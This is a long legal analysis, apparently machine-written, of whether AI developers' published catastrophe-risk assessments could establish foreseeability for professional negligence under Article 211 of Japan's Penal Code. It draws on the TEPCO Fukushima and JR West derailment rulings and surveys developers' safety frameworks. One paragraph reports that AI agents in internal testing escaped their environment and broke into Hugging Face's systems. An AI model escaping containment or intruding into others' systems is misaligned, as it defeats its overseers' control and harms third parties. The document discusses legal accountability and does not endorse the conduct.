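# Would AI developers' own risk assessments make a catastrophe foreseeable under Japanese criminal negligence law?

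## What crime would be charged, and against whom?

Professional negligence causing death or injury is a crime under Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code. A person commits it when they fail to take the care their work requires and someone dies or is hurt as a result. Japanese courts have tried nurses, factory managers, civil servants and company presidents for it, but they convict only if the accused could have foreseen the harm in fairly concrete terms. They acquitted executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) over the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and executives of the railway company JR West over a 2005 derailment that killed 106 people, because the harm was not foreseeable in that way.

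Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish assessments of the catastrophes to which their models might contribute. Suppose a developer writes that its model might help cause mass death, the deaths then occur in Japan, and a prosecutor uses the assessment as evidence that the company's staff could have foreseen them. No Japanese court has yet had to decide whether such an assessment proves that, and no scholar seems to have applied the foreseeability test to documents of this kind, so any answer has to draw on decided cases about other technologies.

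### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Article 211 of the *Penal Code* (Japanese Law Translation, 1907) covers anyone who kills or injures another person by neglecting the care required "in the pursuit of social activities". The maximum penalty is five years' imprisonment or a fine of one million yen. This government-hosted English translation follows the 2017 text, which still separates imprisonment with work from imprisonment without it. An amending act, *刑法等の一部を改正する法律* (Ministry of Justice), has since merged the two. The merged penalty took effect in 2025, and *令和7年版犯罪白書を読んで* (Matsubara, 2026) describes it as the first change in the kinds of punishment since the Code of 1907.

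A five-year maximum is low for a disaster, but it is far above the penalty for simple negligence. A person who kills through simple negligence faces a fine of at most 500,000 yen and no prison. For an injury, the maximum fine is 300,000 yen, and the authorities may prosecute only if they receive a complaint. The penalty therefore depends largely on whether the work counts as "professional", the usual English word for what the translation calls "the pursuit of social activities".

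Courts and scholars generally define 業務 ("business") as an activity that someone carries on repeatedly, on the basis of a position in social life, and that endangers life or body, as Sato (佐藤) explains in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*. They read this definition broadly enough to include hobbies, and even a first attempt if the person means to repeat it. Sato says courts adopted this broad reading because the penalty for simple negligence was so light, and the provision on gross negligence came so late, that they needed another way to punish careless drivers. In Sato's view, the reading departs far from the words of the statute and is hard to reconcile with the principle that punishment should follow personal fault.

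Training and releasing AI models easily satisfies the first two parts of this definition. The third is open to argument. Defence counsel could argue that publishing software, which most people use to write letters and computer code, physically endangers nobody. But the courts have not confined the offence to people who handle dangerous things themselves. The Supreme Court's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015) concerns a health ministry official in the scandal over blood products that infected patients with HIV. He neither made nor sold the products, but his job included helping the minister to prevent harm from medicines, and the court found him guilty under Article 211 for letting the sale and use of the products continue unchanged.

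A developer's own publications would matter here, even before the question of foresight. A company that has written that its model might help an amateur to make a biological weapon will struggle to argue that its work carries no danger to life. A general statement of danger would probably be enough for this element, since the definition concerns the character of the activity, not a particular accident. *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）* (Hihara, 2022), a study of the criminal liability of AI users and makers, treats makers as potential defendants for professional negligence in two imagined cases, one in which a care robot runs someone over and one in which an industrial robot crushes a worker. The parallel is imperfect because neither robot is a general-purpose model and both kill by direct contact. If a court decided that AI development is not professional in this sense, the prosecutor could still allege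 gross negligence, which carries the same penalty under Article 211.

*東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda 前田, 2025), a commentary on the Supreme Court's TEPCO decision, divides negligence into a duty to foresee the result and a duty to avoid it, each of which presupposes that the accused was able to do so. The accused breaches the duty to avoid the result by failing to take a specific precaution that the law required. A general complaint that the company should have been more careful is not enough. The two duties are linked because the court asks whether the danger was foreseeable enough to demand that particular precaution. The prosecutor must also prove causation and that someone died or was injured.

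That last element excludes some of the most striking AI incidents so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that the conduct was criminal in substance but that no existing offence squarely fits it. Article 211 would not fit it either, however careless the company was, because the intrusion hurt nobody. Japanese law has no easy substitute, because the Penal Code punishes negligence only where a provision expressly says so, and many offences, including unauthorised computer access, require intent. *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題* (Hihara, 2023), a doctoral thesis, deals separately with offences that have no negligent version.

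The position changes once an intrusion reaches a hospital and a patient dies. The causal link to the death can be quite indirect. The TEPCO indictment listed 44 people who died because the explosions at the plant forced them or their doctors to evacuate, and 43 of the 44 died after long journeys and waits. A prosecutor could frame an AI case in the same way if, for example, patients died because an attack on a power grid cut off their treatment.

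### Which people would stand trial

Only individuals can be charged under Article 211, because Japanese law fines companies for crimes only where a statute expressly provides for it, and the Penal Code has no such provision for this offence. The Fire Service Act does have one, as the Ministry of Justice's list of negligence offences, *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, shows. Under that act, a person whose professional negligence lets hazardous material escape, creates a danger of fire and so kills someone faces up to five years' imprisonment or a fine of three million yen, and Article 45 makes the employer liable to a fine as well. No statute of this kind covers frontier AI, so however many people die, the company developing it cannot be prosecuted if the only charge is Article 211.

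American and English law can hold a corporation itself criminally liable. In the United States, as Slabe explains, a corporation is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit, while in England it is liable for what a senior manager does within his or her authority. Both rules still require a human wrongdoer, which is why Slabe proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. In Japan, a criminal negligence case can be brought only against individuals. The prosecution of TEPCO's former chairman ended when he died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court's decision the following March concerned only two former vice-presidents.

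Deciding whom to charge is difficult in a company where one team tests a model, another writes the risk assessment and an executive approves the release. In Hihara's account of criminal liability in manufacturing, an employee who takes over a safety task also takes over the duty that goes with it, but only within that field, so someone hired to monitor products after sale is not responsible for their design. Those who delegate the task still have a duty to choose, instruct and supervise the employee properly. Hihara also discusses a Japanese theory that places the duty on whoever both has the information about the danger and is in a position to decide on the remedy, but doubts that it can explain the conviction of the health ministry official.

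Under that theory, a researcher at a frontier developer who drafted the warning but could not stop the release would often avoid liability. The executives who could have stopped it would be more likely to be charged. Publishing the warning weakens their position, because they can hardly claim ignorance of a risk that their own company has announced. Hihara adds that a maker who puts an AI product on the market despite worrying test results takes on a duty to prevent the resulting harm. Japanese courts have not ruled on whether this duty applies to AI, but it would cover a company that finds a dangerous ability in testing and releases the model anyway.

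Japanese scholars often discuss a German case about individual directors' responsibility for a board decision, which Hihara recounts at length. From late 1980, customers of a firm that made leather spray reported breathing trouble, fever and fluid on the lungs. The firm's laboratory could not find the cause. On 12 May 1981, the head of research told the directors that he saw no reason for a recall, and they agreed to improve the warnings on the cans and keep selling the spray. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1990 that each director had been obliged to do everything in his power to bring about a recall, and that none could defend himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him.

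The trial court in that case treated four injuries before the meeting as negligent and 38 after it as intentional, because by then the directors had discussed the reports and decided to go on. Japanese law has a comparable concept, conditional intent, which covers a person who recognises that a harmful result may occur and accepts it. If AI executives had conditional intent to kill, the charge would be homicide, which carries the death penalty, life imprisonment or at least five years in prison. A written warning is some evidence that executives recognised the danger but poor evidence that they accepted it, particularly when the same document describes the company's safeguards, so negligence remains the realistic charge.

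Prosecutors may also charge the user rather than the developer, as they did in the Japanese case that Hihara examines most closely. In April 2018 a man fell asleep while driving on an expressway near Yokohama with his car's driver-assistance system on. When the car ahead changed lanes, his car accelerated and hit a stationary motorcycle and three people beside it, killing one. The Yokohama District Court convicted him of negligent driving in 2020, applying the same analysis of foresight and avoidance. It found that he knew the system might not always respond properly, and it relied in part on the manual's instruction to watch the road at all times.

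In the Yokohama case, the manufacturer's warning helped to convict the driver. A hospital or utility that ran its systems on a frontier model after reading the developer's published risks might be in a similar position. The case is weak authority for such a broad conclusion, though, because falling asleep at the wheel is dangerous in any car. Hihara criticises the court for concentrating on the drowsiness and hardly examining what a driver should do when the automated system itself goes wrong.

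### How concrete must foresight be?

The leading statement of the test comes from a Sapporo High Court judgment of 18 March 1976. By the usual account, staff at Hokkaido University's hospital were operating on a small child in 1970 when a nurse connected the cables of an electrosurgical knife the wrong way round. The knife and a heart monitor formed a circuit that nobody had anticipated, and the current burned the child's leg so badly that surgeons had to amputate it. The court convicted the nurse and acquitted the surgeon, who had been entitled to rely on an experienced colleague.

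Under the court's definition, quoted by Hihara, the accused must have been able to foresee the specific result that the offence describes and the essential part of the causal course that led to it. General and abstract apprehension, with no definite content, does not meet this requirement, which is called concrete foreseeability. The court asks whether an ordinary person of the same standing could have foreseen the result and the essential causal course in the same concrete situation.

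The nurse's conviction shows that foreseeability can be "concrete" without being complete. She could not have explained the circuit, but the court considered it essential only that she could have foreseen that crossed cables might send an abnormal current into the patient. The court also compared her with an ordinary person in the same position. It would compare an executive at a frontier AI developer with other people who do that job, and they can be expected to read what competing developers publish about similar models. One company's risk assessment might therefore help to show what another company's staff could foresee.

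The rival view is called the apprehension theory (*kigukan-setsu*). In its best-known case, babies across western Japan fell ill in 1955 after drinking powdered milk from the Morinaga company's factory in Tokushima, and more than a hundred died. The factory used sodium phosphate to stabilise the milk, but a supplier had delivered an industrial by-product containing arsenic under that name. The managers did not know this and had no particular reason to suspect arsenic. A first trial ended in acquittals, but a higher court ordered a new one, and in 1973 the Tokushima District Court convicted the head of the production section.

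The argument for conviction was that a person who puts an industrial chemical into baby food, with no assurance of its quality, ought to feel uneasy. That unease need not concern arsenic or any other specific poison to require a precaution, which here meant ordering a guaranteed grade of the chemical or testing what arrived. Inoue (井上, 1981), in *監督者の刑事過失について（二）*, a study of supervisors' negligence, discusses the milk poisoning together with a model of negligence for organisations in which many people act. The unease theory is appealing for large organisations because each person in them can plausibly say that he or she could not see the exact danger.

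A developer's published risk assessment would carry very different weight under these two cases. Under the apprehension theory, a statement that a model might contribute to a catastrophe comes close to an admission that the harm was foreseeable, because the company has put its unease in writing. The only remaining dispute is over what it should have done. Under the Sapporo test, the same statement could prove very little, because the prosecutor would have to show that staff could foresee deaths of the kind that occurred and the main steps by which the model would cause them.

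Maeda explains the apprehension theory through the history of post-war Japan. As the economy grew and cars filled the roads, scholars developed a "new negligence theory" centred on the duty to avoid harm. This theory was meant to be lenient, so a driver or manufacturer who took the required minimum of precautions would escape punishment even if some harm was foreseeable. From the mid-1960s, in response to industrial pollution, scholars kept the emphasis on precautions but set the required level very high and no longer insisted on real foreseeability. Maeda remarks that the lenient theory and the severe one have an identical structure.

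Courts today require concrete foreseeability. In Maeda's reading, the lawyers who prosecuted the TEPCO executives were in substance relying on the apprehension theory, and the Supreme Court's decision of March 2025 confirmed again that apprehension is not enough for criminal negligence. An AI prosecution brought now would have to show concrete foreseeability.

It is less certain how long the standard will last. Maeda thinks that judges weigh the value of the activity, the gravity of the expected harm, the degree of foreseeability and the strictness of the precautions the public expects, rather than applying a fixed threshold, and that the balance shifts with public opinion. Pollution pushed the law towards severity within a decade or so, and an AI catastrophe might do the same. But that shift would be of limited use against the people responsible for the first catastrophe unless the court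 that tried them was itself willing to apply a stricter standard.

Hihara argues that an AI system's unpredictability cannot excuse its maker, because that unpredictability gives rise to the duty of care. Hihara adopts the comparison of a zoo director who lets a tiger out of its cage and cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. But the comparison works only when the company knows roughly what sort of harm its model can do, as the director knows what a loose tiger does to passers-by. If staff can foresee only that a model might do something unexpected, punishing them looks very much like applying the apprehension theory. Hihara recognises a version of this danger, warning that negligence will spread too far if "unpredictable behaviour" is what users and operators of AI must foresee. The same concern applies to makers.

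### Could Japan try the staff of a foreign developer?

Most leading frontier developers are American, and their staff train models and approve releases outside Japan. Article 1 of the Penal Code applies to "anyone who commits a crime within the territory of Japan", regardless of nationality. It does not specify where a crime takes place when someone acts carelessly abroad and causes a death in Japan. On the prevailing Japanese view, a crime takes place in Japan if any one of its elements occurs there, and death or injury is an element of the Article 211 offence. Article 1 would therefore normally cover a death in Japan, even if every decision that led to it was made abroad.

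A Japanese prosecutor would have almost no basis for a charge unless someone died or was injured in Japan. Article 3-2 extends the Code to foreigners who commit certain crimes against Japanese nationals abroad. The list in Japanese Law Translation includes homicide, injury, kidnapping and robbery, but none of the negligence offences in Articles 209 to 211. So if an AI-assisted attack killed Japanese tourists in Los Angeles, Japan could not try the developer's American staff for negligence. Article 3, which covers Japanese nationals who commit crimes abroad, also omits these offences, so Japan could not try a Japanese engineer at the company for negligence either. Only a finding of conditional intent would change this, because homicide is on both lists.

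Japanese courts generally do not try a charge this serious in the defendant's absence, so jurisdiction is of little use if the accused stays outside Japan. Prosecutors could arrest an executive who travelled to Japan. They could also investigate the staff of a Japanese subsidiary, but the law requires only precautions that the accused could have taken, and people who sell subscriptions in Tokyo usually have no power over whether a model is released.

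The remaining option is extradition under the 1978 treaty between Japan and the United States, which requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, punishable by more than a year's imprisonment. Article 211 meets the requirement on the Japanese side, since its maximum sentence is five years. The requirement is harder to meet under American law, which punishes unintended killing as involuntary manslaughter. Most states require gross or criminal negligence, a marked departure from ordinary care, while Article 211 requires only a lapse in the care that the job demands. A Japanese prosecutor might therefore have to show more serious fault to have a defendant extradited than to convict him.

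The request would also need enough evidence for an American judge to find probable cause, and the treaty does not oblige either government to hand over its own citizens. The US government's decision on whether to surrender the head of a leading AI company over a risk the company had itself disclosed would be as much diplomatic as legal. The executives most exposed to prosecution under Article 211 are probably those who live in Japan or have to go there.

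## What did the courts say the TEPCO and JR West executives had to foresee?

The JR West and TEPCO executives knew, or could easily have learned, that the general kind of disaster that occurred was possible. Any railway president knows that a train going much too fast may derail, and two of the TEPCO defendants had heard of a calculation that a tsunami could rise well above the level of their plant. The courts acquitted the executives because a conviction required more specific knowledge.

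In both the TEPCO and JR West cases, public prosecutors declined to charge the defendants, a panel of citizens twice voted to overrule the prosecutors, and court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted the case. Maeda recounts this history for JR West, and *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, does so for TEPCO. A case against the head of an AI company might well start the same way, since professional prosecutors rarely bring charges they expect to lose.

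### One curve among 2,000

On 25 April 2005, a driver on JR West's Fukuchiyama Line failed to brake properly for a curve near Amagasaki station. The train entered the curve at about 115 kilometres an hour. The limit was 70, and rush-hour rapid trains would overturn there at 105 to 110. The derailment killed 106 passengers and injured 493.

The prosecution argued that each of three successive JR West presidents should have ordered an automatic train stop for the curve. It relied on JR West's rebuilding of the line in 1996, which tightened the curve from a radius of 600 metres to 304. The straight track before it still allowed 120 kilometres an hour, so a train would now overturn if the driver did not brake. A new timetable added many rapid services and made drivers more likely to run close to that limit. According to the indictment, JR West was also fitting automatic stops, which brake a train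 that is going too fast, on curves with a radius below 450 metres, and other companies' trains had already derailed on curves because of excess speed.

The Supreme Court of Japan (2017) upheld the acquittals of the JR West presidents. The company had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, so the curve where the train derailed was not unusual, and nobody in the company had regarded it as more dangerous than the others. The head of the railway division decided which curves to equip with automatic train stops, and the presidents had few opportunities to see information about individual curves. The court concluded that they could not have identified this curve as especially likely to cause a derailment.

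Other railways' practice also helped the defence. No law at the time required automatic stops on curves. Only three of the JR companies, including JR West, and 13 of the 113 private railways had installed any on curves, and their criteria varied. After the accident the transport ministry adopted an index of overturning risk under which this curve needed an automatic stop, but no Japanese railway had previously used the index to decide which curves to equip. JR West was already equipping the line when the accident happened, and the system came into service two months later, in June 2005.

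The court-appointed lawyers argued that it was enough for the presidents to know that a train will derail if its driver goes far too fast. The court answered that this knowledge could not create the duty alleged in the indictment when the law did not require automatic stops on curves and most railways had none. It based this answer on the facts of the case and did not rule that general knowledge could never be enough.

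### Why the precaution matters

Justice Onuki, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the indictment required foresight of a derailment at this particular curve. Anyone who could foresee a derailment could also foresee deaths and injuries, so that part was not in dispute. But he thought that even a president who knew about the rebuilding, the timetable and the earlier accidents would not necessarily have realised that this curve had a greater need for an automatic train stop than 2,000 tighter curves.

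Onuki reasoned that drivers sometimes fail to brake, so a derailment is possible on any sharp curve. If this general knowledge were enough, the presidents would have had to equip every such curve at the same time or face criminal punishment. He thought this excessive, given the law and practice of the day. He concluded that the degree of foreseeability required depends on the facts of each case and on the precaution that the prosecution says the accused should have taken. He distinguished the Supreme Court's hotel fire cases, in which the accused had neglected known defects in legally required fire protection.

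Maeda takes much the same view in his commentary on the decision. The presidents could foresee, in a sense, that a train would someday derail, but he calls this "very low" foreseeability, too low to require a particular safety device.

On this reasoning, a vague warning could still count against an executive who failed to take a cheap precaution that the law or common practice already required. But it may not be enough that the precaution was cheap. The public prosecutors had themselves charged JR West's director in charge of safety, partly because he knew of an earlier derailment on another line and had remarked that an automatic stop would prevent such accidents. The Kobe District Court acquitted him in 2012. According to Maeda, the court accepted that fitting the device would have been easy, but held that a safety director at a large railway did not fall below the expected standard by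 failing to single out this curve.

Critics object that such a test favours executives who neglect safety research, since they learn less about particular dangers. Maeda finds this objection fairly persuasive, especially for nuclear power. He thinks a nuclear company that ran no accident simulations might be open to a charge of negligence. Onuki noted that nothing suggested the JR West presidents had reason to avoid learning about the danger. A court might therefore be less lenient with executives who had chosen not to learn about a danger.

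### What TEPCO's executives knew

The TEPCO case is closer to a prosecution over AI risk assessments, because the court-appointed lawyers prosecuting it relied on written estimates of a specific hazard. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main buildings of the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the local reference level. The water cut off the power needed for cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated, and hydrogen explosions followed. The main issue at trial was whether the executives could foresee a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site. The prosecution did not have to show that they could foresee an earthquake of that size.

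The main evidence was the Long-Term Evaluation, published in July 2002 by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. Its experts concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused the Meiji Sanriku tsunami of 1896 could occur anywhere in a strip of seabed beside the Japan Trench, about 800 kilometres long and 70 wide. The strip included the area off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. They put the probability of such an earthquake in the strip at about 20% within 30 years.

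The experts based that figure on three large tsunami earthquakes in the strip in 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896), or one every 133 years on average. They assumed that such earthquakes strike at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The probability of at least one in 30 years is then 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. For any particular 200-kilometre stretch, the average interval was about 530 years, and the same formula gives roughly 6%. The 20% was therefore the probability of an earthquake somewhere along 800 kilometres of seabed, not of a tsunami flooding the plant.

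TEPCO obtained its own estimate for the plant in 2008, while rechecking its reactors against revised safety guidelines. An affiliated engineering firm took a model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it to the seabed covered by the Long-Term Evaluation. It then varied the earthquake's position, angle and other features to find the version that produced the highest water at the plant. The calculation gave a maximum of 15.707 metres on the south side of the site. On the seaward side of the first four reactors, the calculated height was only 9.3 metres, but water coming round from the south would still have flooded their buildings.

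Staff took the results to the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division on 10 June 2008. They told him that the Long-Term Evaluation gave no clear grounds for its view, but that TEPCO would have to adopt it because an expert involved in the safety recheck wanted it included. At a second meeting on 31 July, he learned that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least four years. He decided to complete the recheck with the existing method, commission the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and build any defences the study showed were needed. In early August he told the division's head, who did not object.

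### Why the courts found no real possibility

The Tokyo High Court (2023), which heard the first appeal, asked whether the Long-Term Evaluation would have made people running the plant recognise a real possibility (*genjitsuteki na kanosei*) of a tsunami above 10 metres. The judges accepted that the conclusions of so many specialists carried weight and that a nuclear operator should examine them carefully. But they held that the prosecution had not proved its case, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) let that conclusion stand.

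The High Court mainly questioned the reasoning behind the 800-kilometre region. The experts had found too few past earthquakes to say that this type occurred only in the north, so they treated the whole strip as one region and declined to name a location. To the judges, the experts seemed to have included places where nobody could rule out an earthquake, without positive evidence that one would happen there. Some seismologists thought that differences in the seabed between north and south affected where such earthquakes occur, but the Long-Term Evaluation did not address this view. When a TEPCO employee asked a member of the expert group why it had reached its conclusion, he replied only that opinions had been divided but the group had concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere.

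The Headquarters had also expressed doubts about the forecast. In March 2003 it graded its earthquake forecasts from A (high reliability) to D (low), and gave this one an A for magnitude but a C, "somewhat low", for both location and probability. The prosecution replied that the C for location meant only that nobody could say where in the region the earthquake would strike, not that the region itself was in doubt. The High Court was not persuaded. It thought a reader would take the two C grades together to mean that the forecast's overall reliability was quite low.

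The finding that experts had not generally accepted the forecast is more debatable. In 2004 the Society of Civil Engineers asked specialists to divide a total weight of 1 between two views: that such earthquakes happen only where there is a historical record of them, and that they can happen anywhere in the region. Five seismologists gave the second view an average weight of 0.62, while the average across all respondents was 0.41. A later survey split the second view into two versions, which together received 0.65. The High Court said that individual answers varied widely and that the survey had not followed a proper procedure for measuring scientific opinion. Its criticism of the averages is reasonable, but the figures hardly show that seismologists had rejected the forecast, and a court that requires broad agreement will exclude many warnings in a young science.

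Public bodies had mostly not acted on the forecast either. The national disaster council's 2006 planning excluded this kind of earthquake off Fukushima, Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures did not use the forecast in their flood maps, and in 2009 the nuclear regulator classed a revised version as only "reference information". No power company had closed a reactor because of the forecast, but Japan Atomic Power, which ran a plant farther south, built some defences with it in mind. The court-appointed lawyers argued that the disaster planners were concerned with ordinary towns and that the regulator had simply followed TEPCO, but the High Court dismissed this as reasoning backwards from the desired result.

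Evidence in the shareholders' separate lawsuit gives some support to their complaint about the regulator. In August 2002 the regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that the forecast implied. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the two sides agreed to ask a member of the expert group to explain its reasoning. When TEPCO then proposed to include the forecast in a long-term research project, the regulator did not object. A regulator's failure to object is weaker evidence for a company's judgment if the company helped cause it.

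The 2008 tsunami calculation was also weak because it combined two methods that disagreed about where large tsunamis could start. The Society of Civil Engineers had published its method for estimating tsunami heights in February 2002, a few months before the Long-Term Evaluation. That method started from places where past earthquakes had caused tsunamis, then varied the details of each earthquake to allow for uncertainty. It assumed no source along the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers added one there, relying on the Long-Term Evaluation, and then varied the details as usual. The High Court objected that this introduced a different kind of uncertainty, about whether such an earthquake could happen there, and that the resulting height was not reliable enough to show that a tsunami that high was a real possibility.

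None of the courts said how probable a tsunami had to be to count as foreseeable. TEPCO commissioned a probability study in August 2003 and received the report in December 2004. The report gave equal weight to the two views about location and put the annual chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly under 1 in 100,000. The High Court compared this with draft national safety targets of 1 in 10,000 a year for reactor core damage and 1 in 100,000 for containment failure, and considered the risk broadly tolerable. The judges who later decided the shareholders' appeal warned against such comparisons, because a study of wave heights is only the first of the three stages needed to estimate the risk of an accident.

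### What each defendant knew

The High Court examined what each defendant knew. The deputy head knew the most, but his staff had told him that the forecast was unreliable. His superior received a similar account in 2009, including the C grade for location. The chairman had only heard a manager say at a meeting that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres might come, and he didn't know the details of the forecast or the calculation. In August 2008, a second calculation, based on the 1677 earthquake, had produced a height of 13.552 metres, well above the site. The prosecution could not show that the deputy head had learned of this result.

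The deputy head's staff made a written recommendation to plan for the higher tsunami, but the judges gave it limited weight. They found that the staff were worried about getting the recheck approved and did not regard such an earthquake off Fukushima as a realistic prospect.

The court-appointed lawyers also argued that the executives should have gathered more information. The High Court replied that they would then have had to find better support for the forecast than its authors had offered, and to do so before the engineers had finished their study. The court also refused to count doubts about the forecast against the defendants. One senior seismologist had told TEPCO that it needed positive evidence to disregard the forecast, but in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove that the warning was well founded.

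### Why shutdown required stronger grounds

The court-appointed lawyers listed four protective measures TEPCO could have taken: building sea walls, sealing the openings of buildings, making the rooms with vital equipment watertight and storing backup equipment on high ground. They argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until all this work was complete, and did not claim that the company could have finished it before March 2011.

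The High Court doubted that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by finishing the works. Walls based on the 2008 tsunami calculation would have stood on the south side of the site, but the real tsunami came mainly from the east. One estimate suggested that, even with walls designed for the calculated tsunami, the water around the turbine buildings would have been about four to five metres deep or more. Shutting down the plant was therefore the only precaution the judges considered in detail.

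The High Court said that TEPCO, which had a legal duty to supply electricity, could not close a major plant for vague reasons, because an unreliable supply might itself endanger lives. Justifying a shutdown therefore required a fairly high degree of foreseeability. The trial court had already accepted that the tsunami was not wholly unforeseeable, but it acquitted the executives because the grounds for expecting it were not reliable and specific enough to make shutdown a legal duty.

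The court-appointed lawyers thought this unfair. They argued that if the plant was too dangerous to run without sea walls, evidence strong enough to require the walls should also be strong enough to require closing the plant until they were built. The High Court replied that the lawyers had made shutdown the central issue before the trial began, so they had to prove a degree of foreseeability that would justify a shutdown. Justice Kusano, in a separate Supreme Court opinion, agreed that executives would have needed grounds for closing the plant that were strong enough to justify the decision to the company's stakeholders. However, he suggested that a charge based on TEPCO's delay in reporting the calculation to the government might have been arguable.

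The Supreme Court approved the acquittals and the High Court's legal assessment, but it announced no general rule. The appeal raised no valid ground for a further hearing, so the court reviewed the case on its own initiative and found that the High Court's assessment was not unreasonable in the light of logic and experience. It did not define what counts as a real possibility or say how reliable a forecast must be, so another court could convict on stronger evidence without departing from the decision.

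### The same evidence in the shareholders' suit

TEPCO shareholders brought a civil suit against former directors for the company's losses from the same disaster. On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the Long-Term Evaluation and the calculations based on it reliable enough that the directors had a duty to order tsunami defences promptly. It ordered four of them to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed this judgment on 6 June 2025.

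Much of the disagreement was about which precaution the directors should have taken. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years while the reactors kept running. The appeal judges disagreed, reasoning that if the evidence was strong enough to require urgent defences, a tsunami might come at any time and running the plant during the works would be unacceptable. They concluded that the directors would have had to order a shutdown, so the evidence had to be strong enough to justify one. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced about 23% of the electricity used in its area, and replacing that output would have meant burning far more expensive fuel.

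An obvious objection is that this reasoning could give the most dangerous activities the most protection from liability. The worse the possible accident, the more drastic the necessary precaution, and so the stronger the evidence a claimant must produce. CNIC also criticizes the weight that Japanese courts have given to the economic effects of closing nuclear plants.

The appeal judges said that, now that the accident had happened, the law should move towards accepting less concrete foreseeability and imposing heavier responsibility on directors of nuclear companies. The remark was not part of the ruling and concerned civil liability, but it suggests that courts would be less lenient after a second disaster of a known kind than after the first.

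### What a court would ask about an AI developer's warning

If Japanese prosecutors relied on an AI developer's published risk assessment, the reasoning in these two cases would lead the court to ask:

- Who made the warning, and with what expertise? The standing of the authors gives it weight but does not replace reasons.
- How well grounded was it? Data or test results that point towards the harm count for much more than an admission that nobody can rule it out.
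- How specific was it? A danger common to 2,000 curves did not tell the JR West presidents which one to equip.
- Who accepted it? Judges will look at what independent experts, regulators and other companies thought, and at whether any of them acted on it.
- What did the accused personally know? This includes any doubts that colleagues passed on along with the warning.
- What precaution was it meant to support, and would that precaution have prevented the deaths? A warning too weak to justify withdrawing a product might still justify a smaller step.

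## What have AI developers put in writing about catastrophe?

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI developers signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. In 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page report on a cyber attack that its own models had carried out the month before. Developers also publish policies that define dangerous abilities in advance, and reports on whether a new model has them. The wording of these documents matters because the courts in the TEPCO and JR West cases looked closely at how specific a warning was and how firmly its authors endorsed it.

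### Warnings about AI in general

The best-known warning is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The sentence doesn't specify a model, a date or how extinction would come about. It also gives no probability, so someone who put the chance at 1% could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

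A few executives have since offered numbers, usually in interviews or on stage. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%. These are personal estimates, whereas the 20% in the Long-Term Evaluation came from a count of past earthquakes. Amodei's figure is also hard to interpret, because "badly" might cover a dictatorship or mass unemployment as well as mass death.

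Amodei has written more about the danger than most chief executives. In a 38-page essay in January 2026, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also criticised AI "doomerism", which he thought often borrowed its language from religion or science fiction.

On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry", and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that he wanted to slow the most advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. He discussed a coordinated pause between countries but thought it would be hard to arrange soon. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from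 Anthropic, warned that the technology he had helped build could threaten human survival.

Soon after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he called the delay a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded safety concern had prompted it. So a developer can take an expensive precaution while denying that it knows of any specific danger.

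### How the safety frameworks define catastrophe

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Developers write these thresholds largely for future models, so a framework lists what a model might one day do without estimating how likely any of it is.

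OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that destroyed a stock exchange's records could therefore count as severe harm but fall outside Article 211 if it hurt nobody. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that improve themselves. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open an unprecedented one.

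OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out a more detailed threshold for cyber attacks. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

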